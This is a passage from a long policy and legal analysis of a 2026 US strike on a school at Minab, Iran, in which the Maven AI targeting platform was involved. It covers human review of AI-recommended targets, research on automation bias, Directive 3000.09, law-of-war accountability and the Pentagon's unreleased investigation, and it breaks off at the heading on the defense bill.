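Some of their organizations want much more than better human approval. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) calls for a moratorium on using AI as the basis for targeting decisions. The hearing record also includes a June 15 joint statement from Amnesty and others. This is apparently the statement covered in JURIST's *Civil society coalition warns AI warfare erodes humanitarian law safeguards* (2026). In it, more than 200 groups and advocates warned that a human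 in the loop could end up "rubber-stamping" killing.

Human approval amounts to control if the reviewer's decision depends on the facts. For example, a reviewer who would approve a strike on a warehouse whether it held missiles or fishing nets has no real control over the strike. To tell these cases apart and act on the difference, a reviewer needs enough time, information from outside the AI system, the competence to question the system's output, and the power to refuse. Lacking even one of these can make the approval worthless.

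Someone presumably approved the strike at Minab, which hit a school. One failure does not prove that approvals are useless, since careful people also make mistakes. The four conditions help distinguish a mistake made after careful review from an approval given without it.

### Time

At the first day's rate of 1,000 targets in 24 hours, one reviewer working without a break would have 86 seconds per target. Fifty teams working in parallel would each have 72 minutes per target.

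| Pace | One team | 50 teams |
|---|---|---|
| 13,000 targets in 38 days | 4.2 minutes each | 3.5 hours each |
| 2,000 targets in 96 hours | 2.9 minutes each | 2.4 hours each |
| 1,000 targets in 24 hours | 86 seconds each | 72 minutes each |
| 1,000 in one hour | 3.6 seconds each | 3 minutes each |

The figure of 1,000 an hour in the last row was a goal for "tactical decisions" set after an Army exercise, not a count of target packages approved in Iran. A tactical decision may be much smaller than the approval of a strike.

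The other rows somewhat overstate the time available for each target, because they assume that every team works around the clock and that reviewers approve every target. If reviewers rejected one target in five, they would have to examine 1,250 to approve 1,000, and the time for each would fall from 72 minutes to 58.

Adding teams also doesn't give the commander more time per target. A three-star officer who personally examined every target on the first day would still have only 86 seconds for each, even without sleeping. In practice, the commander approves a ranked list and relies on the staff's work, so most of the human control has to happen before the final approval.

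But strike-day time understates the total review, because American planners had been preparing Iranian targets for decades. If analysts studied a radar station for a week in 2024, it may need only a quick look in 2026. This earlier work is a good answer to concerns about the 86-second figure, at least for the roughly 9,000 targets that were not dynamic. For the 4,000 dynamic ones, the time limit often depends on the target, since a missile launcher may drive away no matter how many reviewers are available.

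Minab shows the limits of this answer. The building had been through years of preparation and several reviews, but old work is useful only for facts that have not changed since. The school needed a short, recent check. An analyst who opened a current image and knew to look for changes could probably have seen the dividing wall and the play area within minutes. That check would have fit easily into 72 minutes, but probably not into 86 seconds.

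The US also partly chose the deadline, because it decided with Israel when to begin the strikes. Analysts were reportedly still updating old intelligence when the strikes began.

ARI wants Congress to guarantee at least five seconds for a human decision before an autonomous weapon attacks, with exceptions for urgent defense. That might give an operator time to stop a weapon from firing at a friendly aircraft, but it would not be enough time to discover that a military headquarters has become a school.

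### Independent information

If a reviewer checks the warehouse against the same database entry that Maven used and they match, the reviewer has confirmed that Maven copied the entry correctly, but not what is in the building.

Adding more reviewers helps less when they all rely on the same record. If three people each catch half of all wrong targets and work from separate sources, only one wrong target in eight gets past all of them. If they share a record, they will tend to miss the same targets, so the second and third reviews add very little.

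Stanley told Congress that Maven provides a "single-pane-of-glass" for everyone from the deployed operator to the president. A shared picture reduces the risk that units working from different maps will attack each other, but it also means that an error in the picture reaches every level of approval. Stanley's office has also built AI agents that give staff real-time guidance on the law of armed conflict. If staff come to rely on AI for the target, the evidence and the legal advice, these will no longer be separate checks unless they draw on separate sources.

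Plenty of independent information was available at Minab, including recent satellite images, the school's website and the analyst's note from 2019. Arquilla writes that people remained in the loop but nobody took the time to check the latest satellite images against the old data. That is a commentator's summary, though it fits the reporting on the outdated record. It is still unclear what the person who approved the strike saw. If the screen showed only a set of coordinates labeled as a Guard facility, nothing on it suggested a school.

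### The competence to doubt the system

A reviewer with time and good sources also has to know when to use them. ARI explains that this is harder with modern AI. Older systems such as the Patriot follow fixed rules, so engineers can trace a mistake to its cause. Machine-learning models learn their rules from examples, and on unfamiliar inputs they can fail without the warning signs that operators of older software learned to recognize.

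Few users seem to have had much training. Stanley said in May that the general-purpose platform GenAI.mil had trained more than 30,000 personnel, or about one for every 40 users. That figure doesn't cover Maven, whose users may be better prepared.

Reviewers of the Minab target needed to know that the record was old, not how neural networks work. Users of the target-development platform reportedly saw alerts that the intelligence needed checking again. Bloomberg's sources said some staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much, which would be automation bias if they had reasons for doubt in front of them. Psychologists have studied this tendency for decades, and three experiments are especially relevant.

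In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick gave 80 students a simulated flying task that included watching a set of gauges. Half the students also had a computer aid that alerted them when a gauge needed attention. They knew the gauges were always accurate but the aid could be wrong. When the aid missed something, these students noticed it 59 percent of the time, compared with 97 percent for students without the aid. When the gauges contradicted the aid's instructions, the students who had it followed the instructions about two-thirds of the time.

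Colin Holbrook and colleagues tested a situation closer to targeting in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024). In two experiments with more than 500 people in total, participants played the operator of an armed drone. They saw a quick series of images marked as enemy or civilian, then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot agreed or disagreed at random, and participants could change their answer before deciding whether to fire. When the robot disagreed, they changed their answer in most cases.

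A hypothetical example shows how harmful this can be. If people are right 70 percent of the time alone and switch their answers in 60 percent of random disagreements, then out of 100 disagreements they change 42 right answers to wrong ones and 18 wrong answers to right ones. That leaves 46 right answers, fewer than the 50 expected from guessing.

The largest of the three is *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), by Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, showed them advice from either a human analyst or an AI system, and let them change their answer. People who knew almost nothing about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias was strongest among people with a little knowledge and leveled off among those who knew more. If the same is true of soldiers, a very basic AI course could make some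 of them trust AI more than they would with no course.

These results only partly apply to Central Command. The participants were students and members of the public who made quick decisions alone, and nobody died if they were wrong. Military targeting involves trained staff and lawyers who can consult each other. But training doesn't fully protect against these errors. In an earlier simulator study by some of the researchers who ran the 1999 experiment, professional airline pilots made the same kinds of errors as the students.

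The two 2024 experiments also raise doubts about the popular remedy of having reviewers reach their own view before they see the machine's. Participants did this, and many still switched. An early independent judgment may help more if the reviewer writes down the evidence for it, or if a second person has to resolve any disagreement.

Minab may also have been a different kind of failure from that of the students in 1999, who ignored accurate gauges in front of them. If the approver's screen showed only the old record, a more skeptical person would still not have seen a school unless they had checked another source.

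### The power to refuse

Unlike commanders, analysts mostly cannot refuse a target. Under the Joint Chiefs' doctrine, an intelligence agency's doubts do not limit the commander's authority to attack. This makes sense in war, when somebody has to decide on incomplete information, but it also means the people most likely to notice a mistake have to persuade someone else to act on it.

According to CNN, the senior commanders at Minab had a warning and the authority to wait, but they went ahead. None of the reporting describes anyone objecting to this particular building, or what would have happened to someone who did. The process could evidently continue despite the alerts. A platform that locked an old target until somebody re-verified it would give a junior analyst much more power, but it would delay valid strikes whenever the staff fell behind.

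People sometimes refuse to approve an operation. The late recheck that stopped the operation against the Chinese ship was real human control, because officials changed their decision when they learned the facts.

The number of Maven's suggestions that people reject is one possible measure of control. But a low number is hard to interpret, because it could mean that the suggestions were good or that nobody was checking them. Airport security has a better method, in which software inserts images of fake weapons into X-ray scans and records whether the screener notices. A command could do the same in exercises by planting schools and clinics among the candidate targets. The results would show how often its reviewers catch a protected site, without relying on experiments with students.

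### The case that people are in control

David Deptula, a retired lieutenant general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, distinguished in comments to Schogol between AI that supports the "kill chain", the process of finding and striking targets, and AI that controls it. In his view, the US is rightly using AI to support the kill chain rather than control it, as long as commanders and operators keep appropriate human judgment over the use of force.

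The distinction is worth defending because a decision-support system leaves a point at which a person can stop an operation. The operation against the Chinese ship ended at such a point.

But support can also shape a decision. If Maven reduces 10,000 possible sites to a ranked list of 1,000, the commander chooses from that list but may know little about why those sites are on it. SIPRI (2025), a report from the Stockholm peace research institute comparing autonomous weapons with AI decision support, found that both affect the role of humans in targeting decisions. The critics are asking how much the person giving the order knows, and Deptula's line only shows who that person is.

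Joseph Votel, the former head of Central Command, favors AI in target selection because it can go through far more data than his own staff could. On this view, AI can increase human control, because a commander who has seen more of the evidence makes a better-informed decision. ARI, one of the critics, partly agrees. It calls Maven's object recognition the clearest example of automation improving accuracy and reducing analysts' errors in a supporting role.

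Votel's argument is persuasive if the staff use AI to learn more about each target, and less so if they use it mainly to produce more targets. Lawfare warns that AI can increase the number of targets each operator engages, and with it the number of accidents. It also argues that the military already has the tools to use AI responsibly and lacks only the institutional commitment to do so.

David Petraeus, another former head of Central Command, applied the defenders' view to Minab on October 23. He said AI helped with the targeting, but he believed a person made the final decision. EconoTimes notes that this was his own assessment.

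Petraeus is probably right, since no one has reported that the software launched anything. His view also fits the reported facts about the four conditions: independent information existed, there had been years to use it, the platform had warned its users, and the commanders could have waited. People at Central Command apparently could have controlled this strike but did not use that control to check the building.

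This weakens the official assurance, because Wittman's statement could be true of every strike in the campaign, including this one. A more useful question is at what point people reviewed and verified the AI's work, which 120 Democratic lawmakers asked Hegseth in March, according to Angelus News.

### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Deptula's standard of "appropriate" human judgment comes from *DoD Directive 3000.09 Autonomy in Weapon Systems*. The directive applies that standard to autonomous weapons and to semi-autonomous ones, which engage only targets an operator has selected. It does not require a human in the loop for every attack, and it sets no minimum time for a decision.

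The directive works mainly through testing and approval. Developers must show that a weapon performs as intended in realistic conditions, including when an enemy tries to disrupt it. Senior officials must also review most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. Some systems are exempt, such as supervised ones that defend a ship or base against incoming missiles, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the review in an urgent case. Horowitz presented the Pentagon's latest revision of the directive in January 2023, a year before his study of automation bias appeared. He told reporters that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", according to Breaking Defense (2023).

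Maven falls largely outside these rules because it has no weapon of its own, and the directive excludes systems that are not weapon systems.

If Maven recommends the warehouse, an officer approves it and a ship fires a Tomahawk at the coordinates, the directive mainly governs the missile. It allows software connected to a semi-autonomous weapon to find, point out and rank possible targets, as long as a person keeps control over the selection. The officer's approval would normally meet that condition, even if it took three seconds and the record was ten years old, so the strike on Minab could have complied fully with the directive. Maven's users must also follow other rules, including the law of war and the targeting doctrine, but those rules do not require the directive's senior review for the software.

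On June 5, 2026, a presidential memorandum ordered the defense secretary to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The deadline was September 3. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) still described the "appropriate levels" wording as existing policy in July, but it is unclear whether the Pentagon has since issued the update.

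The Pentagon's planned revision of its autonomous weapons policy could weaken existing rules. In a June 12 letter to Hegseth, Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, asked how the Pentagon would reduce the risks if a revision shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgment. DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reported that he was also concerned about the compressed timetable.

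The Pentagon could also extend the rules to systems like Maven. CSIS argues for treating the software kill chain as a weapon system in its own right, while Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* recommends a narrower update to the existing definitions. Some members of Congress also want to write human oversight into law.

Under the broader definition, Maven's recommendations would be tested more like weapons are. But officials would have to decide which parts of the system count as the weapon. If they counted only the software that ranks targets, Maven could pass every test and still recommend a school, because the error at Minab was in the database that supplied Maven.

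## The legal duty to verify, and who is responsible for a mistaken strike

Directive 3000.09 mostly does not cover Maven, but the law of war applies however the Pentagon classifies its software. That law regulates attacks, so a commander has the same duties whether a target came from Maven, a paper map or an informant.

### The rules and how they bind the United States

The most basic rule, distinction, allows an attacker to aim only at combatants and military objectives. A building is a military objective if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A building can therefore lose that status after it is recorded as a target. If the imaginary warehouse held missiles in 2015 and holds fishing nets now, it is no longer a lawful target.

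The rule of precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify that a target is not civilian, and to take constant care to spare civilians when planning and carrying out an attack. The rule of proportionality forbids attacking even a real military target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage.

Proportionality gives little protection when the target record is wrong. Just Security explained in its March analysis of the Minab strike that a planner who took the school for an unoccupied military building might have expected few civilian deaths, so the attack would have passed the proportionality test. *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL* (international humanitarian law, or the law of war) ties intelligence analysis to all three legal judgments (Voss, 2025).

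These rules appear in the First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which the United States has not ratified. Most of them still bind the United States as customary law, which consists of practices that countries follow because they regard them as legally required.

| Rule | Where it appears | Status for the US |
|---|---|---|
| Respect the law of war and ensure that others respect it | Geneva Conventions, Common Article 1 | Treaty law |
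| Attack only military objectives | Additional Protocol I, Article 52(2) | Custom |
| Do everything feasible to verify targets, and avoid excessive civilian harm | Additional Protocol I, Article 57 | Custom |
| Presume that a school is civilian if there is doubt | Additional Protocol I, Article 52(3) | In the Pentagon's own manual, which it strengthened on this point in 2023 |
| Definitions of war crimes | Rome Statute of the International Criminal Court | Not a party, but observes much of the substance as custom |

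Countries disagree about how much the duty to verify requires. In *Was the Attack on an Iranian Primary School a War Crime?*, Kumar (2026) of Human Rights Watch writes that Australia, France, the Netherlands and Côte d'Ivoire read it as requiring accurate intelligence about protected buildings and civilian life before an attack. The Pentagon's Law of War Manual sets a lower standard, requiring people to act in good faith on the information available to them at the time and to show diligence, but not to do everything possible.

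That difference could determine the outcome of a case like Minab. An officer who trusted a false record in good faith has a better defense under the American reading. Under the stricter reading, the first question would be why the military had not obtained a better record.

### Whether the time saved has to go into checking

What is "feasible" depends on the operational environment, the time available and the resources at hand. If software saves hours of work, a check that an overworked staff could not manage in 2003 may be feasible now.

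But the law does not require the military to spend the saved hours on verification. Suppose ten analysts each work eight hours a day, and every target takes one analyst six hours to compile and two to verify. The team finishes ten targets a day. If software then compiles the files almost instantly, the commander can keep the team at ten targets a day, with eight hours to verify each, or raise the number to forty, with still only two hours each.

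Forty targets would be lawful if two hours is enough to verify them properly. If it isn't, the commander can no longer blame a lack of time, because the time went to thirty more targets. The excuse would be better if those thirty were missile launchers about to fire, but the commander would need to explain the urgency of striking a building that has stood in the same place for years.

What is feasible also depends on a commander's rank. Kumar quotes commentators who argue that a measure beyond a junior commander's authority may be feasible for a very senior one, so the duty to obtain information can extend to "potentially the highest levels". A junior officer given three minutes per target may have done everything feasible, while the general who set the pace may not have.

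Using checking software can itself become a precaution. If a program can easily compare every old target with recent images and public maps, running it would seem feasible. Maven gained such functions after the strike, which suggests that they were technically possible beforehand, though it doesn't prove that anyone in Central Command could have used them in February.

The American phrase "information available" is open to a similar argument. Maven draws on open sources, and the school had a website, so a lawyer could argue that the information was available to Maven's users. A court might reply that a web page is of little use to an officer who has no reason to look for it.

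### The dispute over Minab

Human Rights Watch argued in March that the strike was unlawful even if nobody meant to hit a school. Sarah Yager, its Washington director, said in the group's *Iran* that the preliminary findings showed a violation that "cannot be boiled down to a blameless mistake". The International Commission of Jurists (2026), a group of judges and lawyers, likewise told the UN Human Rights Council that failing to take precautions is itself prohibited.

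Just Security's analysis reached much the same conclusion with more careful reasoning. On its face, a strike aimed at a civilian building violates the principle of distinction, although the US makes an exception for a reasonable, good-faith belief that the target was military. The failure to verify is a separate violation. The analysis found that using such old data for a fixed site was "difficult to reconcile" with the duty to do everything feasible to verify a target.

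On April 2, more than 100 US-based experts in international law wrote that the strike probably violated the law of war, and that it could be a war crime if those responsible were reckless. A reply published by Just Security argued that a mistake breaks the law only if it was unreasonable in the circumstances, and that relying on this intelligence was "perhaps" unreasonable, but settling that would require more inquiry. In September, *The Limits of the Law of Armed Conflict* (Trumbull, 2026) argued more generally that this body of law is badly suited to giving the public quick answers after civilians die.

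The reply fairly criticized a letter that relied on a preliminary investigation. Later reports have made the mistake look less reasonable, since they describe an analyst's lost correction, ignored warnings and no assessment by civilian-harm specialists. If those reports are right, the military very probably breached its duty to verify, though such a breach is not automatically a war crime.

### The UN mission's finding

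The UN Human Rights Council's fact-finding mission on Iran went further on September 17, finding reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. In passages quoted by *UN Report*, the mission described the failure to identify the school as "beyond mere negligence" and said the US had acted "wilfully", in the sense of recklessly.

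"Reasonable grounds to believe" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The mission's chair, Sara Hossain, described its evidence in a speech to the council four days later, published as UN Geneva's *HRC 63- Human Rights in Iran* (2026). Investigators had used satellite images, video and expert advice, and had interviewed 73 witnesses for the whole report, which also covers Iran's deadly crackdown on protesters. Iran had not let them into the country. Hossain said further investigation was needed.

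The mission had neither the Pentagon's investigation nor any answer from Washington, so it was better placed to say what happened to the school than what American planners knew. Recklessness depends on what people knew. The mission also attributed recklessness to "the US", whereas a criminal court would have to find that a particular person was reckless.

Some of the criticism has come from lawyers who do not want to defend the war. Opinio Juris' *The Iran IIFFM’s Unconvincing War Crimes Analysis* (2026) rejects the mission's reasoning, although its author calls the attack on Iran an act of aggression and has no doubt that American forces committed war crimes during it. Rona (2026), in *Parsing the UN Fact-Finding Mission’s Report on U.S. Strikes in Iran*, thought the mission could have said more to make its case convincing.

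One difficulty is deciding which crime to charge. Opinio Juris' *The Iranian School Strike* (2026) explains that the law has separate prohibitions on deliberately attacking civilians and on indiscriminate attacks, which include those not directed at a known military objective. The missiles at Minab seem to have been aimed at one building, which most people would not call indiscriminate. The strike could still qualify if a building that nobody has properly verified cannot count as a "known" military objective. That reading makes sense, but a defense lawyer would contest it.

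The mission also examined a strike on a sports hall in Lamerd that killed at least 22 people the same day. The US denies carrying it out. According to Rona, the objection was to a weapon that throws fragments over a wide area. This is closer to the ordinary meaning of the word.

### When an honest mistake is a defense

Suppose the imaginary warehouse is now a clinic, and three officers each approve a strike on it. The first never looks at the date of the record. The second sees that the record is ten years old, realizes there is a serious chance the building has changed use, and approves anyway. The third knows it is a clinic. Lawyers would call the first officer's conduct negligent, the second's reckless and the third's intentional.

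| State of mind | UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia | Rome Statute | US military's usual reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligent | Not a war crime | Not a war crime | Not a war crime |
| Reckless | Can be a war crime | Probably not a war crime | Not a war crime |
| Intentional | War crime | War crime | War crime |

Authorities disagree on whether an officer who attacks civilians recklessly, rather than deliberately, commits a war crime. The Yugoslavia tribunal held in the Galić case in 2003 that someone who "recklessly attacks civilians acts willfully", and the International Committee of the Red Cross also considers recklessness sufficient. But the Rome Statute generally requires intent and knowledge, and the US military normally interprets "willfully" as "deliberately". After an American aircraft attacked a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel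 had broken the law of armed conflict but said the term "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

An honest belief that the building is military is a good defense to the charge of intentionally attacking civilians. It is a weaker defense to recklessness, which Human Rights Watch defines as consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. The second officer may sincerely think the building is probably still a warehouse, yet be reckless for not finding out.

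In March, Just Security said a war crimes prosecution was unlikely to succeed, partly because there was no evidence that commanders had known of the misclassification. CNN's July report of ignored warnings weakens that conclusion but does not overturn it, because the warnings were reportedly about old intelligence in general.

Long target lists make this kind of general warning hard to judge. In an example with invented numbers, a commander knows that 300 records are old and that about one in 100 such sites has become civilian. The risk for any one building is only 1 percent, which a court might not call substantial, but the chance that at least one of the 300 is civilian is about 95 percent. The usual definition of recklessness does not settle which of these risks counts. A commander who approves targets by the hundred could plausibly be reckless about the list as a whole without being reckless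 about any single building on it.

### The civilian-harm teams

The Pentagon once employed people to reduce that risk. Lloyd Austin, the previous defense secretary, adopted a plan for preventing and responding to civilian harm in 2022 and turned it into a formal instruction in 2023. Congress wrote a related Civilian Protection Center of Excellence into law. The safeguards included civilian environment teams to advise on the people and buildings around a target, and red teams to challenge the planners' assumptions.

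Under Hegseth, the Pentagon dismantled 90 percent of its civilian-harm teams, according to a ProPublica investigation that Kumar cites. Hegseth also abolished the civilian environment teams and replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force. He described the change as a move toward "maximum lethality" and complained of "overbearing" rules of engagement. In July 2025, seven months before the war, retired military leaders had publicly raised concerns about the planned cuts.

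A civilian environment team working on Minab could have listed the schools and clinics near the base, studied who came and went, and asked for the school to go on the no-strike list. A red team might have asked why a military building had its own street entrance and a painted soccer pitch.

The teams could also have helped by questioning the timing of the attack, even if they never corrected the record. Changing the time of an attack is a recognized precaution. The strike came during school hours on a Saturday, and the same missiles would probably have killed few or no children at night. Planners may have had good reasons to strike the base in the first hours of the war, but with the teams involved, someone would have had to explain those reasons.

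It is still uncertain whether the teams would have saved the school. They would have had to cover a first-day list of more than 1,000 targets. People also reviewed the building after 2019 without correcting the database, and some of those reviews may have happened while the program still existed. A former Pentagon staff member has only speculated that the cuts contributed. But the cuts removed people whose main job was to look for this kind of mistake, just before the number of targets rose sharply.

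### The people in the chain

American military prosecutors would probably not charge anybody with a war crime, because the Uniform Code of Military Justice, the criminal law for service members, lists none. They would have to use general offenses such as murder or manslaughter. The retired military lawyer Brian Cox likened doing so in targeting cases to forcing "a square peg through a round hole."

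Just Security suggested dereliction of duty, under Article 92 of the Uniform Code of Military Justice, as a possible charge. A prosecutor would need to show that a particular person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it. The prosecutor would not need to prove that anyone meant to hit a civilian building.

The analyst who flagged the school in 2019 seems to have done the job properly. A case against an analyst would more likely concern whoever was responsible for keeping the official record current. It isn't publicly known which agency had that responsibility, or whether the 2019 note reached that person. Article 92 covers only uniformed personnel, so it would not apply to a civilian intelligence analyst.

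The responsibility of the target officer who produced the coordinates would depend on whether they simply accepted the record. Doctrine required officers to review intelligence from all sources. The officer could answer that the list was very long, that the DIA had supplied the label, and that Maven had recommended the site. Just Security warned that software of this kind may give an old error "a false aura of analytical confidence". This might reduce the officer's blame, but it does not remove the duty to check. The military lawyer who advised on the target has a stronger excuse, because a legal review of the same outdated record would not have exposed the mistake.

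The approving commander could be responsible for recklessly approving the strike or, under the doctrine of command responsibility, for failing to prevent or punish crimes by subordinates. But if the subordinates were only careless, they committed no war crime for the commander to prevent or punish.

Under the Rome Statute, the knowledge test for command responsibility is met if a military commander "should have known" of the crimes. Just Security instead cites the statute's test for civilian superiors, which requires knowledge or conscious disregard of clear information and is harder to prove. The case for personal recklessness still looks stronger than the case for command responsibility, but an investigator would have to establish which commander saw the warnings, exactly what they contained, and whether there was time to act.

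Defense Secretary Hegseth is further from the decision. Kumar argues that Hegseth's cuts and rhetoric may amount to systemic recklessness, but accepts that Hegseth's own role is an open question. To hold him criminally responsible, a prosecutor would have to show that he knew these policies made a strike on civilians likely, and connect the policies to the strike on this building.

The defense secretary is a civilian, so the military code does not apply to him. The federal war crimes law covers civilians, but it is aimed at intentional killing and injury, with exceptions for collateral damage and lawful attacks. It also lets the secretaries of defense and state give the Justice Department their views on a prosecution, so a serving defense secretary could have a say in a case about his own conduct.

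Past cases suggest that anyone is unlikely to face serious punishment. Kumar writes that American inquiries from Belgrade in 1999 to Baghuz, Syria, in 2019 examined whether troops had followed the rules of engagement but did not investigate possible war crimes. Kumar also writes that the Pentagon disciplined personnel in only a few cases. The personnel involved at Kunduz received minimal discipline.

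### The state and the supplier

The case against the United States as a state is the simplest. Just Security's *On Ambassador Waltz’s Defense of Potential Law of War Violations* explains that a violation by a country's armed forces is an "internationally wrongful act" for which the country is responsible. It would be enough to show that American forces carried out the strike and that it broke the law, for example because they had not done everything feasible to verify the target. Nobody would have to identify a guilty officer or prove recklessness.

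A state responsible for a mistaken strike owes full reparation, including compensation and rehabilitation for victims. It must also investigate, and the Pentagon's own rules require this after a credible allegation. These duties are hard to enforce because the US has not formally admitted responsibility, and an international court usually could not hear a claim against it without its consent. In earlier cases, the US made ex gratia payments, giving victims money without admitting wrongdoing. Trumbull warns that the focus on individual accountability should not obscure what the state owes.

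Suing the software supplier would be much harder. A claimant would have to show that Maven was defective and that the defect caused the strike. Palantir could answer that the false record belonged to the government, that users saw alerts about old intelligence, and that a person approved the attack. Anthropic would be even further removed from the strike, since it is unclear whether Claude was used for this target at all.

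American law also protects military suppliers. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court held that a contractor is generally not liable for a design if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about. This defense fits a helicopter part better than software that changes every few weeks, because it may be hard to say which specifications the Pentagon approved for the software. Suppliers also have a defense that covers combat. Families of people killed when the USS *Vincennes* shot down an airliner sued the government and the makers of the ship's Aegis air-defense system, and a federal appeals court dismissed the lawsuit in 1992.

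A supplier would be more exposed to legal liability if it had known about a dangerous flaw and hidden it. None of the reporting on Minab alleges this.

### The responsibility gap

Philosophers have worried for two decades that there may be nobody to blame when a machine makes a deadly mistake. Andreas Matthias argued in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004) that people are responsible for a machine only if they can control and predict what it does. A machine that learns can behave in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have foreseen, so it may be unfair to blame either.

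Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that a just war requires somebody to be responsible for each death. If a fully autonomous weapon commits an atrocity, its programmers may not have been able to predict it, its commander did not choose the target, and punishing the machine would be meaningless. Sparrow concluded that it is wrong to use such weapons.

The main reply is that the people who design, approve, limit and use a system can share responsibility, as Marcus Schulzke argued in *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013). A commander who uses a weapon knowing it is sometimes unpredictable is responsible for taking that risk, much as someone who releases a dangerous dog in a park is responsible even without knowing whom it will bite.

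The reply works well against Sparrow's argument in the case of Maven, because the system was not an autonomous weapon, its mistake was easy to foresee after the Belgrade bombing, and several people could have prevented it.

Another gap, which predates AI, is that several people may each deserve some blame for a mistaken strike without any of them meeting the standard for a serious crime, and a criminal court has to convict each person individually. For example, an analyst may have filed a note in the wrong system, an officer may have trusted a label, a commander may have been in a hurry, and a secretary may have cut the staff who might have noticed the mistake.

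AI can widen this gap by making it harder to establish what each person knew. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* and Opinio Juris' *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law* (2026) both argue that AI software shapes people's judgments.

Software could also narrow the gap by logging who opened a file, how long they spent on it and which alerts they saw. This would help an investigator distinguish an officer who never saw a warning from one who dismissed it. The reply to Sparrow also depends on commanders knowing roughly how often their tools are wrong. A commander who has no error rate for Maven cannot knowingly accept the risk, though relying on Maven at that scale without asking for one could itself be negligent.

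## What Congress has asked for: the unreleased investigation and new legal limits

Since nobody is likely to stand trial for the strike on Minab, Congress may have the best chance of getting a full explanation from the Pentagon. It can also change the rules before the next war, and it has made more progress there. Both chambers have drafted limits on military AI, but the investigation of the strike has not been released.

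### The letters and the missing report

In March, 46 Senate Democrats wrote to the Pentagon about the school, and more than 120 House Democrats wrote to Hegseth. Lawmakers asked whether a person had verified the target and at what stage people had reviewed Maven's AI output.

On June 19, KABC's *Pentagon Nears Completion of Investigation Into Deadly Iran School Strike* (2026) described the inquiry as in its final stages. On July 13, more than two dozen senators, led by Gillibrand, gave the administration a week to disclose the findings. According to *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026), they wanted a briefing, an unclassified version for the public, and a plan listing specific changes to prevent a repeat. They wrote that by Iran's count of more than 175 dead, the strike would be the US military's largest civilian casualty incident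 since 1991, when it bombed a shelter in Iraq and killed more than 400 people.

The week passed without a report. Representative Jason Crow, a Colorado Democrat, sent another letter on October 13. Two days later, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers had told staff to hold the report until at least after the November 3 midterm elections, although it had been nearly finished for months. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) and Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) both relay Bloomberg's story, so they don't independently confirm it.

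The Pentagon does not seem to have released the report by early December, a month after the vote. But Bloomberg had already described part of the remedy, the changes to Maven, in September.

### The reasons for the delay

The Pentagon's standard answer in July was that the investigation was "ongoing". In May, Admiral Cooper had called the inquiry "complex" because the school was on an active cruise missile base. That explanation is weak because walls had separated the school from the base for about a decade, and the school's location does not explain why the inquiry would take longer than five months.

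An unnamed official gave CNN a better reason for the delay, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*. The Pentagon had assigned the inquiry to a general from outside Central Command, and the findings reached the command in April. The official said the command then needed to look further into the causes because the mistakes went back years. This is believable, given the missed note from 2019 and the unconnected databases. It could explain a delay into the summer, but not why advisers would choose a release date after an election.

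CNN's sources also said that Central Command had "locked down" the interviews with service members, so only a few officers could read them. That secrecy hurt the military itself, because commanders who were still choosing targets in Iran could have used the information. It also left much of the evidence about the strike under the control of the command that carried it out.

Two sources gave different explanations for the missing review by the Defense Intelligence Agency. One said it could not run at the same time as the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when the agency assessed American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites without being asked. That assessment undercut Trump's claim that the strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. Both explanations could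 be true, though officials would be uncomfortable giving Congress the second.

### What a subpoena could do

Democrats wrote all of these letters, and as the minority in both chambers they could only ask. A committee can subpoena documents and testimony, but the majority normally controls that power. Rogers, the Republican chairman of the House Armed Services Committee, had shown little interest in investigating how the military uses AI.

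The members elected in November take their seats on January 3, 2027. A Democratic majority in either chamber would choose the committee chairs, schedule the hearings and control the subpoenas there, and could call Cooper and the investigating general to testify. If Republicans had majorities in both, the report's release would still depend on Hegseth, or on Republicans willing to press him.

A subpoena would not guarantee a public account. The Pentagon could give the committee a classified version that members may not discuss publicly, or claim executive privilege and fight the subpoena in court for months. Withholding money can work faster. The defense policy law for 2026 held back a quarter of the travel budget of Hegseth's office until the Pentagon gave lawmakers unedited video of strikes on suspected drug boats.

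Lawmakers will also need to ask more specific questions than they asked in March. An investigator would learn more by asking for the date of the newest image anyone opened, the names of the commanders who saw the warnings, and a copy of what the approving officer saw on screen. Most of that could stay classified, but the age of the image and the number of people who dismissed a warning could probably be released without helping an enemy much.

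### How far the defense bill has got

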